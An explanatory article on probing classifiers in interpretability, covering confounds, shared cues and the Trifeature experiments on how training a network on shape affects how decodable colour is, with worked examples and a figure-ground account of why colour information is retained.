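# When a Probe for One Concept Detects Another: Shared Cues and Confounds in Probing Experiments

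## What a probe measures and what it leaves open

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether the network encodes some concept, such as the colour of an object in an image or the part of speech of a word. Probing is a method in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. It takes little compute and produces a single number, usually an accuracy, which is easy to overinterpret. A network trained only to name shapes may also encode colour, even though its task doesn't require it, and a probe labelled "shape" may respond to colour.

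Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. A year later, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image networks and called the classifiers "probes". They compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without disturbing what they measure. Their probes predicted the same classes as the network itself, but they noted that other labels could be used to ask, "Is there any information about factor ___ present in this part of the model?" Much later work asks this question about other factors. Unlike a thermometer, whose maker knows what moves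 the mercury, a probe picks up whatever cues help predict the labels in its training examples.

### From activations to a score

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A layer with 2,048 units gives every image a vector x of 2,048 activations. To build a probe, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs labelled examples through the network, and stores each example's vector from the chosen layer with its label. The researcher then trains the probe on only these vectors and labels, without the images.

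Most probes are linear. A linear probe computes the score

s = w·x + b

which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A score above zero counts as "concept present", a score below zero as "concept absent". Logistic regression, the usual way to find w and b, turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It then adjusts the weights to make −log p small, on average, for examples that have the concept and −log(1 − p) small for examples that lack it. With seven colours instead of a yes-or-no question, the probe has one set of weights per colour, and the highest score wins.

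The weights w also define a direction in activation space. The score rises along this direction and stays constant perpendicular to it. Researchers call the direction a concept activation vector (CAV), or concept vector for short. The target concept is the one the labels mark and the probe is named after.

A probe's accuracy is informative only on held-out examples, which were not used to train it. A linear probe with 2,048 weights can almost always fit a hundred training examples whatever their labels, even random ones. Held-out accuracy then has to be compared with chance, the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% for two equally common classes and about 14.3% for seven. The baseline is higher when one class is more common than the others. If nine in ten test examples lack the concept, a classifier that always answers "absent" scores 90%. A concept is decodable from a layer when a probe predicts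 it from that layer's activations better than chance on held-out examples.

Many studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two positive examples score 2.1 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 1.0 and −0.7. The positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 negatives tend to score above positives. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, only on the order of the scores. If a probe scores every example above the cut-off, but all positives higher than all negatives, its AUROC is 1 while its accuracy on classes of equal size is 50%.

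### Colour from a network for shapes

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images of single objects in ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, and controlled how often each shape appeared in each colour. A smaller version, with seven shapes and seven colours on a grey background and every combination equally common, is enough to follow the procedure.

Suppose a researcher trains a network to name the shape in each image, using labels such as "triangle" and "square" that include no colours. The researcher then freezes the network, runs new images through it and records the activations at a late layer. Next, the researcher fits a second classifier, the colour probe, to predict each image's colour from those activations. If the probe names the right colour on 60% of held-out images, against a chance level of 14.3%, then colour is decodable from a network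 trained only to name shapes. Hermann and Lampinen found that colour was decodable from such networks.

Suppose a researcher now wants to train a triangle probe on the same frozen network and collects a thousand images, half triangles and half squares. In this collection, 90% of the triangles happen to be red and 90% of the squares blue. Trained on the labels "triangle" and "square", the probe reaches 90% accuracy on held-out images from the same collection, but it classifies a red square as a triangle.

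People easily confuse these two cases, since both involve shape, colour and one set of activations. The colour probe shows something unexpected about the network, which kept colour information that its task did not require. The probe may be working correctly, since it was trained on colour labels and responds to colour. In the triangle case, the unexpected result is that the probe learned to detect something other than triangles. The network may still represent triangles perfectly well.

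The triangle probe can use colour only because the shape network's activations carry it. But a triangle probe trained on better-chosen images can ignore colour even when it is decodable from those activations.

### Confounds and shared cues

Redness in the triangle collection is a confound, a property that accompanies the target concept in the examples, so a probe can score well by detecting it instead of the concept. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) defines a closely related notion, spurious correlation, as a feature that predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Redness fits this definition because it predicts triangles in this collection, but a triangle can be any colour. The confound is specific to these thousand images, and another collection might have a different one.

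Two kinds of examples bring it into the open. In a balanced set, the target concept and the suspected confound are statistically independent, so that knowing the shape says nothing about the colour. Mismatched examples break the usual pairing outright; here they are blue triangles and red squares. Imagine one probe that reads only colour, answering "triangle" for red and "square" for blue, and another that reads only shape and gets it wrong one time in ten, whatever the colour. Their accuracies follow by arithmetic:

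| | Original collection | Balanced set | Mismatched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads only colour | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Probe that reads only shape, with errors | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Nobody could tell these probes apart on the original collection. Testing on held-out images does not help, because they have the same pairing of shape and colour, and collecting more images of the same kind would not help either. Switching to AUROC does not solve the problem. If the colour-only probe gives every red image one high score and every blue image one low score, and ties count as half, its AUROC is also 0.90 on the original collection, though it drops to 0 on the mismatched examples. Actual probes tend to put some weight on each property, so their results fall somewhere between the two rows.

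A shared cue, unlike a confound, is an input property that gives evidence about two concepts at once. Where a red triangle meets a grey background, the pixel values jump from grey to red. That jump shows where the triangle ends, so it is evidence about both shape and hue. Balancing the colours across shapes removes a confound between them, but the shared cue remains as long as colour differences mark the outlines, as they still do for a blue triangle or a red square. This is one possible reason for a shape network to keep colour even when no colour goes with any particular shape.

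### What a high accuracy supports

Someone who reports 90% accuracy for the triangle probe might mean that the activations contain information about triangles, that the probe responds to triangles, or that the network uses this information to name shapes. Each of these claims can be true while another is false, and the accuracy is direct evidence only for the first.

Finding that information is present in a layer shows little, because, as Alain and Bengio point out, a layer can only keep, lose or rearrange the information it receives about the input. In a coloured image, for example, the pixels already determine the object's colour. To show why form matters, Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with its raw file contents. The raw contents hold more information, but a person could recognise the danger in time only from the photograph. A linear probe's success therefore shows that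 the layer contains something predictive of the label in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

High probe accuracy does not show that training put the information there. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue from the mathematics of random features that a rich enough layer with random weights already lets a linear probe read out almost perfectly any property that varies smoothly enough with the input. Their result holds in the limit of very many features, and how far it applies at the widths of real networks is an empirical question. It is still a reason to distrust high accuracy reported without a comparison to the same network before training.

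Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it can mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. A more powerful probe may instead compute the property itself from other information in the activations.

Accuracy cannot show whether a probe responds to its target concept, because logistic regression minimises a loss computed only from activations and labels, not from what the labeller meant by "triangle". Any direction that predicts the labels lowers this loss, so if redness also predicts them and is easier to read from the activations, it will get much of the weight. Barez and colleagues give an example from language: word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe can succeed by detecting how common a word is. Only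 examples that do not follow the correlation can distinguish the two explanations.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov attributes this to training the network and the probe in separate steps. The network first learns its task, then the probe learns from the network's activations, and the original task plays no part in the probe's training. The colour probe could score 60% even if the network's later layers ignored colour completely. Barez and colleagues call such information "leftover" from earlier processing. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

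Barez and colleagues accept probes for establishing that a property is encoded, comparing layers, auditing a network for sensitive information, early detection, and suggesting hypotheses for causal tests. They reject probe results as evidence that a network uses a property, or as a basis for judging whether a system is safe.

The entry about encoding is hard to reconcile with the word-frequency example from the same source. The entry is correct if "information" is meant in the statistical sense, where anything that changes the odds of a label counts as information about it. In that sense, redness is information about triangles wherever triangles tend to be red. Few people who read that a network "encodes triangles" will take it that way, so "decodable" is the safer word.

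In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) are stricter about causal questions and write that probing should only be used to generate hypotheses about them. They allow that a signal that is only correlated with the concept may sometimes be acceptable, if the correlation still holds on the inputs where the probe will be used. A triangle detector can rely on redness, for example, in a factory that paints all its triangles red. But activations have many dimensions, which makes accidental correlations easy to find. Sharkey and colleagues therefore call for tests on data from outside the training distribution that varies in the ways that matter for the task.

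## Colour in networks trained on shape: the experiments

The colour probe's 60% score in the example above was invented, but Hermann and Lampinen ran the real experiment to address a disagreement in the literature. Some theoretical work suggested that training compresses away whatever a task doesn't need, yet other researchers had decoded such properties from trained networks. Photographs are poorly suited to resolving this because nobody knows exactly how colour, texture and shape are related in them, so Hermann and Lampinen generated their own images and set those relationships themselves.

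### The images, the networks and the probes

Their dataset, Trifeature, has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations of shape, texture and colour, or 100,000 images in all. Each shape fits inside a square of 128 by 128 pixels, which they rotated by up to 45 degrees either way and placed at random on a canvas of 224 by 224, so more than two thirds of each image is background.

Their written description does not specify the colour of that background. It was probably not plain white, since white is one of the object colours and a white object would have been invisible against it. An object colour that contrasts with the background can help a network find the object. The background also affects how easily a probe can recover the object's colour. If the background is uniform, only the object changes the average colour of the image, so that average alone is a good indicator of the object's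 colour.

Hermann and Lampinen trained two kinds of convolutional network, which process an image by sliding small filters across it: AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50. Each network learned to name one property: shape, texture or colour. Seven of the ten values of each property appeared in training. The 3,430 training images work out at ten for each of the 343 combinations, so an object's colour gave no clue to its shape. In each of the 3,570 validation images, at least one of the two irrelevant properties had a value absent from training. For example, a shape network might have to recognise a triangle in a new colour, so memorising which shapes came in which colours would not have helped.

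They then froze each network and trained linear probes, which they call decoders, on its upper layers. In AlexNet, they used the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it, in which every unit receives input from the entire previous layer. In ResNet-50, they used the activations just before and after the final averaging over image positions.

The examples used for the probes were balanced, so a colour probe on a network trained on shape could not predict colour from shape. Each probe was trained with 36 combinations of settings, and the version with the highest validation accuracy was kept. This selection probably inflates the accuracies a little, but it should do so for trained and untrained networks alike.

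### Colour before any training

The first measurements used untrained networks with random weights. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, and from ResNet-50. Shape was less decodable and texture less still, but both were above the 14.3% chance level.

Random weights can allow perfect accuracy because a filter computes a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values in a small patch, and almost any weights give different sums for different colours. For example, a filter that covers one pixel and weights its three values by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.5 for pure red, (1, 0, 0), and 0.1 for pure blue, (0, 0, 1). A second filter with weights −0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.6 for blue and −0.3 for red, which the network's next step sets to zero because it is negative. These two activations are enough to separate the two colours, and AlexNet's last convolutional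 layer has 256 filters. A linear probe only has to find a weighted sum of their outputs that separates the colours.

Random filters also preserve some information about shape, even though no single pixel reveals it. Hermann and Lampinen also used images in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, with the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified either letter with more than 60% accuracy, against a chance level of 4.3%. With ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25% before the final averaging.

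Probe accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, even with random weights. The standard AlexNet passes 9,216 activations into these layers, which Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed to 29 units each to suit the small number of classes. That reduction is bound to lose some information, so the width of the layers probably explains part of the fall. Hermann and Lampinen leave the effect of width as an open question, and it could also affect other comparisons of probe accuracy between layers.

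### What training on shape changes

Hermann and Lampinen call a property enhanced if it is more decodable from the trained network than from the untrained one, and suppressed if it is less decodable. Training enhanced the property that the network was trained to classify, unless decoding accuracy was already at its ceiling. It suppressed the other properties without removing them. In an AlexNet trained on shape, the accuracy of decoding colour was lower than before training but still above 14.3%, and it fell from one layer to the next. The same suppression appeared in ResNet-50 after its final averaging and in networks trained on the letter images.

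A probe could already decode colour from the untrained network, and training on shape reduced its accuracy. Without this baseline, someone who found that colour could be decoded above chance from the trained network might conclude that learning shapes had taught the network about colour.

This comparison has a small flaw, because Hermann and Lampinen rescaled the images by the dataset's mean and standard deviation only for the trained networks. The two accuracies therefore differ in preprocessing as well as in training. Preprocessing alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because whether accuracy for a property rose or fell depended on what the network had learned to name.

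### When colour also predicts the label

In the next experiments, shape and colour were correlated in the training images. When the correlation was perfect, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could label every image correctly from either property. After this training, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer and first fully connected layer, shape was even less decodable than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. When shape was instead perfectly correlated with texture, shape was the more decodable of the two. In both cases, the property that was more decodable after training had also been easier to decode from the untrained network. The rankings were the same in ResNet-50.

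Hermann and Lampinen could tell which property a network had learned only because they probed it with images in which shape and colour varied independently. When each shape always appears in the same colour, a network that recognises colours gives the same answers as one that recognises shapes. A network trained to classify shapes on such images may therefore have learned to recognise colours, and a shape probe's poor performance on it may accurately reflect how little the network represents shape.

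They then weakened the pairing. At a conditional probability of 0.5, half the triangles are red and the rest have other colours, while shape still determines the label. Colour generally stayed as decodable as in the untrained network or less so, although they had expected it to become more decodable as it became a better predictor of shape. The amount of suppression hardly changed with the strength of the pairing, and the correlated property was slightly enhanced only at 0.9. At least below 0.9, a probe's accuracy on colour is therefore a poor gauge of how closely colour followed shape in the training data.

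By contrast, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a 2026 paper on why networks pick up misleading features, reports that a misleading label's "availability" to the network, a different measure from probe accuracy, rose as its correlation with the true label rose. Labels that the network learned sooner had higher availability, so a correlation may affect what a network learns first without proportionately affecting what a probe can decode at the end of training.

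### An easy feature against a more reliable one

Colour and shape differ both in how easy they are to compute and in how well they predict the label. To vary these two properties separately, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small fully connected network on strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each string held an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs can compute. The other half held a hard feature, the "exclusive or" of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum can compute this, so the network needs an intermediate step.

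The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's match varied from 50% (chance) to 100%. Networks were then tested on examples in which only one of the features still predicted the label, to show which one they relied on. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. This is a poor strategy, because the two features' mismatches with the label are independent, so the hard feature is more likely to be right wherever they disagree. Always following the hard feature gives 90% accuracy, and using the easy feature as well can't improve on that.

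Probes on the last hidden layer decoded the easy feature with fairly high accuracy, even when it matched the label only half the time and so could not have helped the network predict it. They decoded the hard feature reliably only when the behavioural tests showed that the network was using it. A stronger probe, with a hidden layer of 64 units and 2,048 training examples, recovered the hard feature only slightly better. The value of a single input remained decodable with around 80% accuracy, even if it belonged to a feature that predicted nothing. When the network was not using the hard feature, it therefore retained information about the individual inputs but not the combination of them, which it would have had to compute.

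They also followed one case through training, with the easy feature at 65%. Before training, a probe decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and decoded the hard feature only at chance. The network learned the easy feature first. As it learned the hard one, its use of the easy feature declined, and so did the probe's accuracy for the easy feature, though neither fell to chance.

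If colour behaves like the easy feature, a successful colour probe is weak evidence that the network uses colour, because the easy feature was decodable whether or not the network used it. Decoding the hard feature was much better evidence that training had built a representation of it. But this result comes from one toy task, and a wide enough layer with random weights could make hard features decodable too.

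*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* extended the idea to images. The 2023 paper distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label (its predictivity) from how readily a network picks it up (its availability), and finds that availability can outweigh predictivity. Changing the extent, colour and spatial frequency of the background changed how prone networks were to learn shortcuts. The unspecified background of the Trifeature images may therefore have affected what the networks learned as well as the probe's accuracy.

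### How much of the colour is carried over

The simplest explanation of the Trifeature results is that much of the colour information in a shape-trained network is carried over from the input. Colour was fully decodable before training, and training on shape made it less decodable. Similarly, in a later experiment on strings of zeros and ones, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that a probe could decode a simple feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network.

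Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole patterns of activations. For each network, they measured how much its activations differed between each pair of images, and correlated these differences across networks. Two networks trained on shape correlated at 0.62, about the same as two untrained networks, while two networks trained on texture correlated at 0.41. Networks trained on different properties resembled untrained networks more than they resembled each other. These results fit the idea that much of the initial structure survives training, but they are weaker evidence than the probe results because Hermann and Lampinen found that the easiest feature can dominate such comparisons.

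The inference that colour information carried over from the untrained network concerns only the net result, because training might have destroyed some of that information and built some anew without changing the final accuracy. One could test this by fitting a colour probe to the untrained network and applying it unchanged during training, to see whether colour stays in the same directions of activation space. Colour probe accuracy was also already 100% in some untrained layers, so it could not have shown any increase in colour information there.

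The other gap in the argument is that it does not establish why the network keeps any colour information. The training loss penalises wrong shapes and has no term for colour, so colour information may remain because the final layer ignores it and it does not increase the loss. It is equally possible that some remains because it helps the network find the object.

The first possibility has a mathematical version in contrastive learning, where a network learns without labels by giving similar outputs to altered copies of one image and different outputs to different images. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves, under idealised assumptions, that for any feature there are two networks with the lowest possible loss, one that separates the feature's values perfectly and one that discards them, so the objective alone does not determine whether the feature is kept. The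 paper also proves that if all the images the network has to tell apart share the same shape, every optimal network discards shape and has to use something else, such as colour or texture. Neither proof is about training on shape labels, but they show that a network can reach a low loss whether it keeps a feature or loses it.

### Properties that become clearer with training

Carry-over can't fully explain why some properties that a task leaves unlabelled are decodable. Hermann and Lampinen cite a 2016 paper by Ha Hong, Daniel Yamins, Najib Majaj and James DiCarlo as evidence that "category-orthogonal" properties, which do not depend on what kind of object an image shows, are decodable from networks trained on naturalistic images. The object's position is one such property. Hong and colleagues studied the ventral stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects, and found that these properties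 become easier to read out at its later stages. A network model showed the same trend.

This result does not necessarily contradict suppression, because the two studies made different comparisons. Hermann and Lampinen compared the same layer before and after training, whereas Hong and colleagues compared later stages with earlier ones. The studies also used different images. The colour of a lone object is easy to extract from the pixels, so further processing can improve little on it. An object's position in a cluttered scene is hard to extract until the object has been separated from its surroundings. A network may have to learn that separation to recognise objects, which would also make their position easier to extract.

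Ease of extraction doesn't explain everything, however. Texture was the least decodable property in the untrained networks, so it had room to improve, yet training on shape suppressed it too. The safer conclusion is that training can make an irrelevant property more or less decodable, depending on the images and the task. In a busy photograph, an object's colour also depends on which pixels belong to the object, so training on shape might well make colour more decodable there, though the Trifeature results can't show whether it would.

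### How strongly a network represents colour

A probe measures whether a property can be decoded from the activations, which is different from how much of their variance the property explains. To measure the latter, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) reversed the regression, predicting the activations from the label and recording the share of variance explained.

A property can be perfectly decodable from a layer and still explain little of the layer's variance. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 10 for red objects and −10 for blue ones, and the second is 1 for triangles and −1 for squares, with every combination equally common. Both properties are perfectly decodable, but the first unit has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so colour explains 99% of the total variance and shape 1%.

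Lampinen and colleagues found a milder version of this in trained networks. They trained a small network to report an easy and a hard feature of its input through separate outputs, until it reported both correctly on all held-out examples. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses these results for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature about 5%. The hard feature still mattered despite its small share. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction for either feature, the network's answers about that feature flipped and its answers about the other stayed the same, except after very large shifts for the hard feature.

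They trace the gap to two causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. Training a network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own pattern of activations, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. A feature present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

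During training, the variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. In one network that Lampinen and colleagues examined unit by unit, signals about other inputs grew too. They suggest that those inputs may have been weakly correlated with a task feature by chance, or that the growth may be a side effect of how networks learn. Either way, it complicates the carry-over account a little, because training can apparently amplify a signal the task doesn't require.

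For images, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to name an object's colour, texture and shape together, with 32 runs for each kind of network. The images resembled Trifeature but had simpler shapes and textures and no random rotation. At the final pooling layer, colour explained the most variance in plain convolutional networks, while shape explained the most in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Both kinds of network learned colour first. The main difference is that a ResNet has residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. The researchers suggest that these connections may favour properties that extend over a large area, as shape does, but adding them to the small networks for strings of zeros and ones did not produce a comparable shift.

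The ResNet result also depended on the scene. Shape's lead shrank when the networks had only two classes per property to choose from. When the image contained two more objects that the network had to ignore, colour and texture overtook shape, even though the network still had to report the same properties of the same object. I would not have guessed the direction of that change, and the paper also calls it surprising.

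These differences affect any classifier trained on the activations. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature and trained new classifiers on their activations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A probe is also a classifier trained on activations, so when its target concept and a confound predict the labels equally well, it tends to rely on whichever is more strongly represented. Methods that summarise activations by their largest sources of variation have a similar bias. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, a network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one, and it stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

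There is less evidence from more realistic images. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Fel and colleagues (2024) of ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In that study, simpler features tended to emerge earlier and to matter more to the networks' decisions, though complex ones still played a part. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) and *SynCo* (2026) both use pairs of Trifeature images to test how networks combine information from two inputs, which is a different question from how training on shape affects colour. Direct evidence on that effect still comes mainly from AlexNet and ResNet-50. Lampinen and colleagues also tested transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models, but on letters, brackets and sentences. Since changing from plain convolutional networks to ResNets reversed the order of colour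 and shape, the results for colour may not transfer to vision transformers.

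## How colour can help a network find the object's outline

The Trifeature results don't explain why a shape network keeps any colour information. One possible explanation, the figure-ground account, is that colour helps the network separate the object (the figure) from the background. According to this account, the network has to find an object's outline to identify its shape, and it can find the outline only where the object and background differ. If the two are equally bright, the network has to rely on a difference in colour.

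A network may need only pieces of an object's outline to identify its shape, since three corners may be enough to identify a triangle. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, froze networks trained to classify images and trained a small read-out module to predict which pixels belonged to the object. The module could recover object masks, so the networks did carry figure-ground information. But in one example, a network correctly classified a bird although the module recovered only part of its silhouette. A network still needs some difference between the two sides of an edge to detect even one corner.

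### An object that vanishes in greyscale

The following example is an illustration, not data from an experiment. It uses linear RGB, in which the red, green and blue values are proportional to the amount of light. The background is grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the object is a pinkish red, (1.0, 0.35, 0.5). Luminance, which approximates how bright a colour looks to a person, is

Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

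This gives 0.500 for the background and 0.2126 + 0.2503 + 0.0361 = 0.499 for the object, so the object practically disappears in a greyscale version of the image. The two are easy to separate in colour, where the distance between them is √(0.5² + 0.15² + 0²) ≈ 0.52, compared with 0.87 between the grey and pure white.

Suppose another image shows the same shape in bluish green, (0, 0.65, 0.5). Its luminance is 0.501, and its distance from the grey is also 0.52. A network could find both objects by assigning a pixel to the object if its colour is more than 0.26 away from the background's. This rule produces the same mask, a map of the object's pixels, for both images. To name the shape, the network has to separate the object from the background, but it doesn't have to distinguish red from green.

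The luminance formula describes human vision, but a network can weight the channels differently. A filter that averages red, green and blue gives 0.62 for the red object, 0.50 for the background and 0.38 for the green object, so by this measure the red object is brighter than the background and the green object is darker. An experimenter who wants to force a network to use colour therefore has to define "equally bright" for that network.

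### How the hue stays readable

If the network needs only the difference, it is less obvious why a probe should find the hue. The reason is that a network has to compute the difference from simpler parts. A single weighted sum can't do it, because a sum that rises as a pixel becomes redder than the background must fall as the pixel becomes less red. Most image networks use rectified units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Two of them are enough for this example:

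u₁ = max(0, R − 0.5), "redder than the background"

u₂ = max(0, 0.5 − R), "less red than the background"

| Pixel | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey background | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinkish-red object | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bluish-green object | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sum in the last column is the mask, which is the same for both objects. But the layer that contains u₁ and u₂ also carries information about hue. A linear probe that subtracts u₂ from u₁ and sums the results over the image gets a positive score for the red object and a negative score for the green one. A network could find objects of any colour by using a similar pair of units for each of the three channels, and the pattern across all six units would distinguish many more hues.

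The hue disappears when the next layer keeps only the sum, but only if the two units have exactly equal weights. With weights of 1.0 and 0.8, the mask has a height of 0.5 for red objects and 0.4 for green ones. The shape is just as clear in both, so correcting the imbalance would do little to reduce the training loss, and a probe can still use the difference in height to tell the colours apart. Colour should then become less decodable from layer to layer without vanishing, as Hermann and Lampinen found in AlexNet. But colour information carried over from the input could fade in the same way, so their result doesn't favour either explanation.

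### What would tell the explanations apart

A third explanation is that colour predicts the shape in the training images. It can't account for the main Trifeature result, since shape and colour were independent there, but it matters for photographs, in which bananas are usually yellow. The three explanations lead to different predictions about how well a probe can decode colour from a network trained on shape:

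| Change to the training images | Colour helps find the outline | Colour is carried over from the input | Colour predicts the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and background have equal luminance | Colour survives training better than when brightness reveals the outline | No difference | No difference |
| Background colour varies from image to image | The network keeps the contrast with the background better than the hue itself | The object's hue is harder to decode both before and after training | The network keeps the hue itself |
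| All images are in greyscale | Less colour than after training in colour | About as much colour | Less colour than after training in colour |

In the greyscale case, the researcher trains the network on greyscale images and then probes it with coloured ones. A first-layer filter that looks at one pixel computes w₁R + w₂G + w₃B. In a greyscale image, all three channels have the same value x, so the filter computes (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)x. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so each training step changes all three by the same amount. The differences between the weights, which let the filter respond to hue and not just overall brightness, therefore keep their random initial values unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. Because the network has learned about shape but could not learn about colour, it isolates carry-over well and is a useful second baseline beside the untrained network.

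Greyscale training removes both the coloured outlines and any link between colour and shape, so it doesn't separate the first explanation from the third. Separating them requires training in colour, with every shape equally common in every colour.

### Colours of objects and backgrounds in photographs

The figure-ground account is more plausible if real objects differ in colour from their backgrounds. Rosenthal and colleagues (2018) outlined the main object in each of 20,840 photographs by hand and compared its colours with those of the rest of the image. Objects tended to have warmer, more saturated colours than backgrounds. The US National Eye Institute provides the data and a summary on its NEI Data Commons page *Object Colors Statistics*.

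The difference may be larger in this collection than in photographs generally. People selected the images from more than 200,000 because they contained a salient object, and a strong colour helps make an object salient.

Rosenthal and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish animate from inanimate objects by colour alone, and these did about as well as classifiers trained on shape features. Colour in photographs therefore helps both to locate an object and to identify it, so a network trained on photographs might keep information about colour for either reason.

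*Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) examines a network trained for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel with the kind of thing it belongs to. The paper reports that this network was most sensitive to the difference between warm and cool hues, and suggests that these hues often separate foreground from background. The network was not better at colour overall, scoring 0.15 on a measure of how consistently a network groups striped images by colour, against 0.22 for a classification network and 0.81 for a simple algorithm without learning. These results would fit a network that keeps a useful contrast and neglects other differences in hue, but the paper offers the explanation only as a possibility.

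There is also evidence that networks use colour to identify objects. In *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), around 20% of the units in the deeper layers of a network trained on colour photographs were colour-selective. The network got 27.50% of images wrong in colour and 51.12% in greyscale. The extra errors in greyscale could come from lost outlines or from lost information about what the objects are.

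Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, also tested networks on images with swapped colour channels, which helps with this ambiguity. The swap would turn the pinkish red of the example into a blue, (0.35, 0.5, 1.0), and leave the grey unchanged. The distance between the two colours would still be 0.52, because swapping channels never changes distances in RGB. If the networks used colour only for outlines, they should have done better on the swapped images than on greyscale ones. With ordinary training they did worse, which suggests that they also relied on the objects' usual colours. The test isn't conclusive, because units tuned to warm objects on cool backgrounds would also fail after the swap.

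### How the training task affects colour

In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries and colleagues (2022) asked whether such a network divides colours into categories, as people do. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and replaced its output layer with a new classifier, in effect a colour probe. They trained this classifier on images that each showed one word in a colour from one of several narrow bands of the hue spectrum. They then tested it on all the hues in between to see where its answers changed from one band to the next.

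If the network represented hue as a continuum, these borders should have moved whenever the researchers moved the training bands. Over many repetitions with four to nine bands, the borders largely stayed in place and divided the spectrum into about seven regions. The pattern of shifts overlapped by 74% with a simulation of fixed categories and by 48% with one of moving borders. Because hues also differ in luminance, the researchers repeated the experiment with varying background luminance and distractors, and found similar borders.

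They also trained the same architecture on the same images to distinguish natural from man-made scenes. This network had some fixed borders too, but they did not divide the spectrum into human-like categories. Since the images were the same, carry-over from the input alone can't explain the difference. The figure-ground account could explain part of it, because a network may be able to classify a scene without outlining any object. But it doesn't explain the seven stable regions of hue, since finding outlines requires only contrast. The usual colours of objects seem to explain those regions better.

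Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, come closer to separating colour from brightness. They gave five ImageNet-trained networks images of 50 objects, each in 12 hues with the same average luminance and saturation. The results were similar when they repeated their main analysis with luminance defined as the average of red, green and blue, which suits a network's input better than the formula based on human vision.

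Taylor and Xu compared trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50 with 100 randomly initialised copies. The activations for different colours of the same object were further apart in the trained network at every layer sampled. Taylor and Xu conclude that training helps a network retain colour information. This seems to contradict the suppression in the Trifeature experiments, but the training images and the measures were different. In ImageNet, colour helps to identify objects. Distances can also grow without colour becoming more decodable, for instance if training makes activations larger in general.

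They mainly asked whether networks represent colour separately from form. For each object, they recorded which of its 12 colours produced similar activations, and correlated these similarity patterns between objects. If a network encodes colour the same way for every object, the correlation is close to 1. It was above 0.98 in the first layer of every network and fell in the later layers, though much less in untrained networks.

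Taylor and Xu also found this decline in a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, so it does not depend on objects having their usual colours during training. In stylised images, the colours and textures of a randomly chosen painting replace those of the photograph, so an object's colour no longer indicates what it is. For textured objects, the decline was slightly steeper than after ordinary training, and for plain silhouettes it was no different. A network can therefore learn to combine colour with form even when colour does not predict the label.

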